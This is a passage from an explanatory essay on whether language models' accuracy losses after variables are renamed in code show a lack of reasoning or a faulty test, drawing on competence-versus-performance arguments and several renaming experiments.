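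If people who can reason lose as much accuracy after renaming as a model does, the size of the loss is poor evidence that the model can't reason. The loss may still be a good reason not to let the model approve code on its own.

### Performance, competence and faulty tests

The faulty-test position rests on a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates this with babies. They drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer when researchers show them an object that appears to float, which suggests that they do know.

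Applying the distinction can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees might be unable to speak only because of their vocal tracts, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee. It learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer: giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting the task to each. In one of his examples of adapting the task, people's ability to recognise fragments of photographs dropped suddenly as the fragments got smaller, while that of image classifiers declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the fragments using people's responses. When others chose fragments using the classifiers' responses, the classifiers' performance dropped suddenly too.

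A fair test with confusable names might likewise give people names that look alike and give models names with similar tokens. If the model has to answer without writing out its steps, the test might put similar limits on people by asking them to answer at once, without paper.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that neither passing nor failing a single test establishes whether a model has an ability. A model that can't answer in the required format may still show the ability in the probabilities it gives to possible answers. In the running example, a tester could check whether the model gives 3 or 9 the higher probability, even if its written answer is unusable.

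#### Evidence that the test can be at fault

Changes that have nothing to do with meaning can lower a model's accuracy. Li and colleagues added optional spaces after operators in Java code without changing any names. Llama-3 8B's accuracy at repairing, summarising and translating the code fell from 43.2% to 34.9%. The 70B version lost less than half a point. At least for small models, a loss of several points after renaming could therefore come from a change in how the tokenizer splits the text.

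New symbols can also add work. In letter puzzles, a solver sees ABC become ABE and has to work out what MNO should become. Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, found that models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which models did badly without tools. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* treats counting as a separate demand that may hide a model's ability to reason by analogy.

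Conflicting results for the same models are another reason for caution. When Spiess and colleagues renamed CRUXEval programs, GPT-5.2 lost far more accuracy than Gemini 3 Pro. In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's experiment on the same collection, GPT-5.2 gained 1 point and Gemini 3 lost about 10. The experiments used different prompts and new names, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska set a five-minute limit for each question. The reversal suggests that names alone don't determine the size of the loss.

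The scoring method can also mislead. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska made up to two altered copies of each program and reported the share of distinct programs a model solved. If a program counted as solved when the model solved either copy, the models had up to two chances at each renamed program. That might help explain why eight of the nine models improved after renaming on LiveCodeBench.

Another of their edits moved the last one or two passes of a loop outside it. Every model's score fell to roughly a quarter to a third of its original value, likely because the edit was possible in only about 30% of programs and the others counted as failures.

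#### When the excuse runs out

The faulty-test position can be used to excuse any failure unless it leads to predictions. If strange tokens cause the drop, familiar names that carry no relevant meaning should reduce it. If the answer limit causes it, a higher limit should reduce it. Firestone describes a difference between people and machines that seems to remain after such checks. Nine image classifiers could learn to tell whether two shapes were touching, but could hardly learn to tell whether they were the same. People find both tasks easy, and neither blurred vision nor a restricted choice of labels could explain the difference.

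A model may do worse after renaming because it no longer recognises a published question and can't recall the answer. In that case, some of its earlier correct answers came from memory, so its original score was too high. This would support what Le and colleagues say about inflated scores, but it wouldn't show that the model is unable to reason.

### What different patterns of results would mean

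The positions lead to different predictions about which names should lower performance. The table applies only if the researchers have ruled out chance and used the same programs throughout.

| Result | What it supports | Test to separate the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drops only under neutral names | Names as evidence, if good names had helped; faulty test, if the placeholders were hard to tell apart | Use more distinct placeholders, and try new inputs to check for remembered answers |
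| Accuracy drops only under misleading names, and wrong answers follow their meaning | Names as evidence, with too much trust in names; also strict invariance | Keep the names but require a line-by-line trace |
| Accuracy drops only under confusable names | Faulty test, if tokens or rare names caused it | Use equally rare names with as many tokens that are easy to tell apart |
| Accuracy stays the same but reasoning gets longer | Names as evidence, with names saving effort; human parity, if people also take longer | Limit the reasoning to its length on the original code |

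Each of the first three results could also support human parity, but only if people show the same pattern after the same preparation.

If a model loses accuracy only under neutral names, that counts against the view that it reads its answers from names, because misleading names should then hurt it more. GPT-4o came close to this pattern on contest solutions. Misleading names hardly affected it, though it also lost accuracy under confusable names and words from an unrelated field. Comparing its accuracy on old and new inputs would show whether the original names had mainly helped it remember answers.

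The second pattern is the strongest evidence of misplaced trust, because strange tokens or a short answer limit would not normally push answers in that direction. Two models in Shen and colleagues' experiment showed this pattern when choosing between descriptions. If tracing the code line by line corrected a model's answers, the model could follow the code but had not done so reliably. If the trace itself went wrong wherever a name was false, the names would be affecting how the model reads each line.

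Llama 4 Maverick lost noticeable accuracy on ordinary classes only under confusable names. That loss is three or four of the 37 classes, so it is weak evidence. A larger version of the same result would suggest that the model confuses variables or has trouble with rare strings. The result would still be a failure under strict invariance, but it would give no reason to think that the model had been using the meanings of names.

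The reasoning models that Lam and colleagues tested came close to the last pattern, losing almost no accuracy but reasoning at much greater length. The edited programs also contained useless code and more complicated conditions, so names may not explain the extra length. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le and colleagues found that correct answers were about equally long under neutral and misleading names (a ratio of 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 1.12), which gives no sign that the models spent extra effort resisting misleading names. Limiting the length of reasoning would show whether a model needs the extra steps, since accuracy should fall only if it does.

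### Whether robustness is enough

A model can give the same answers after renaming without reasoning well. It might recognise a well-known algorithm from its structure and recall the usual result, or make the same mistake under every set of names. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* similarly argues that a system that looks up sums in a giant table isn't competent at addition, because it fails on any sum the table leaves out. It counts a system with a general method as competent, even if the method is nothing like a person's.

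Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tried to measure the quality of reasoning directly. Experts read the explanations that models gave with their correct predictions on the original LiveCodeBench programs, without knowing which model had written each explanation. They counted an explanation as sound only if it correctly described how the program got from the input to the output. By this standard, 55% of Llama 3.2's correct answers and 50% of Mistral's had flawed explanations, compared with 10% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

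The judged soundness of a model's explanations did not match its robustness to renaming. Mistral's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 38.2% after renaming, although half its correct answers on the original code had come with faulty explanations. Gemini 3's explanations were almost always sound, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 68.1%. Mistral may have benefited from a second chance at the renamed programs, if it had one, and a time limit may have hurt Gemini. A written explanation can also differ from how the model reached its answer. Still, the results are a reason to test robustness and soundness separately.

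A renaming test also needs a counterpart in which the answer should change. In the running example, the list `[4, 7, 5, 6, 9, 8]` has three rises and two falls. Changing `price > previous` to `price < previous` makes the function return 2 instead of 3, although it is still named as a function that counts rises. A model that answers 3 under every set of names and also after this edit has passed the renaming test without following the code. Varying the comparison, the input and the names together makes it much harder to succeed by remembering an answer or relying on a name.
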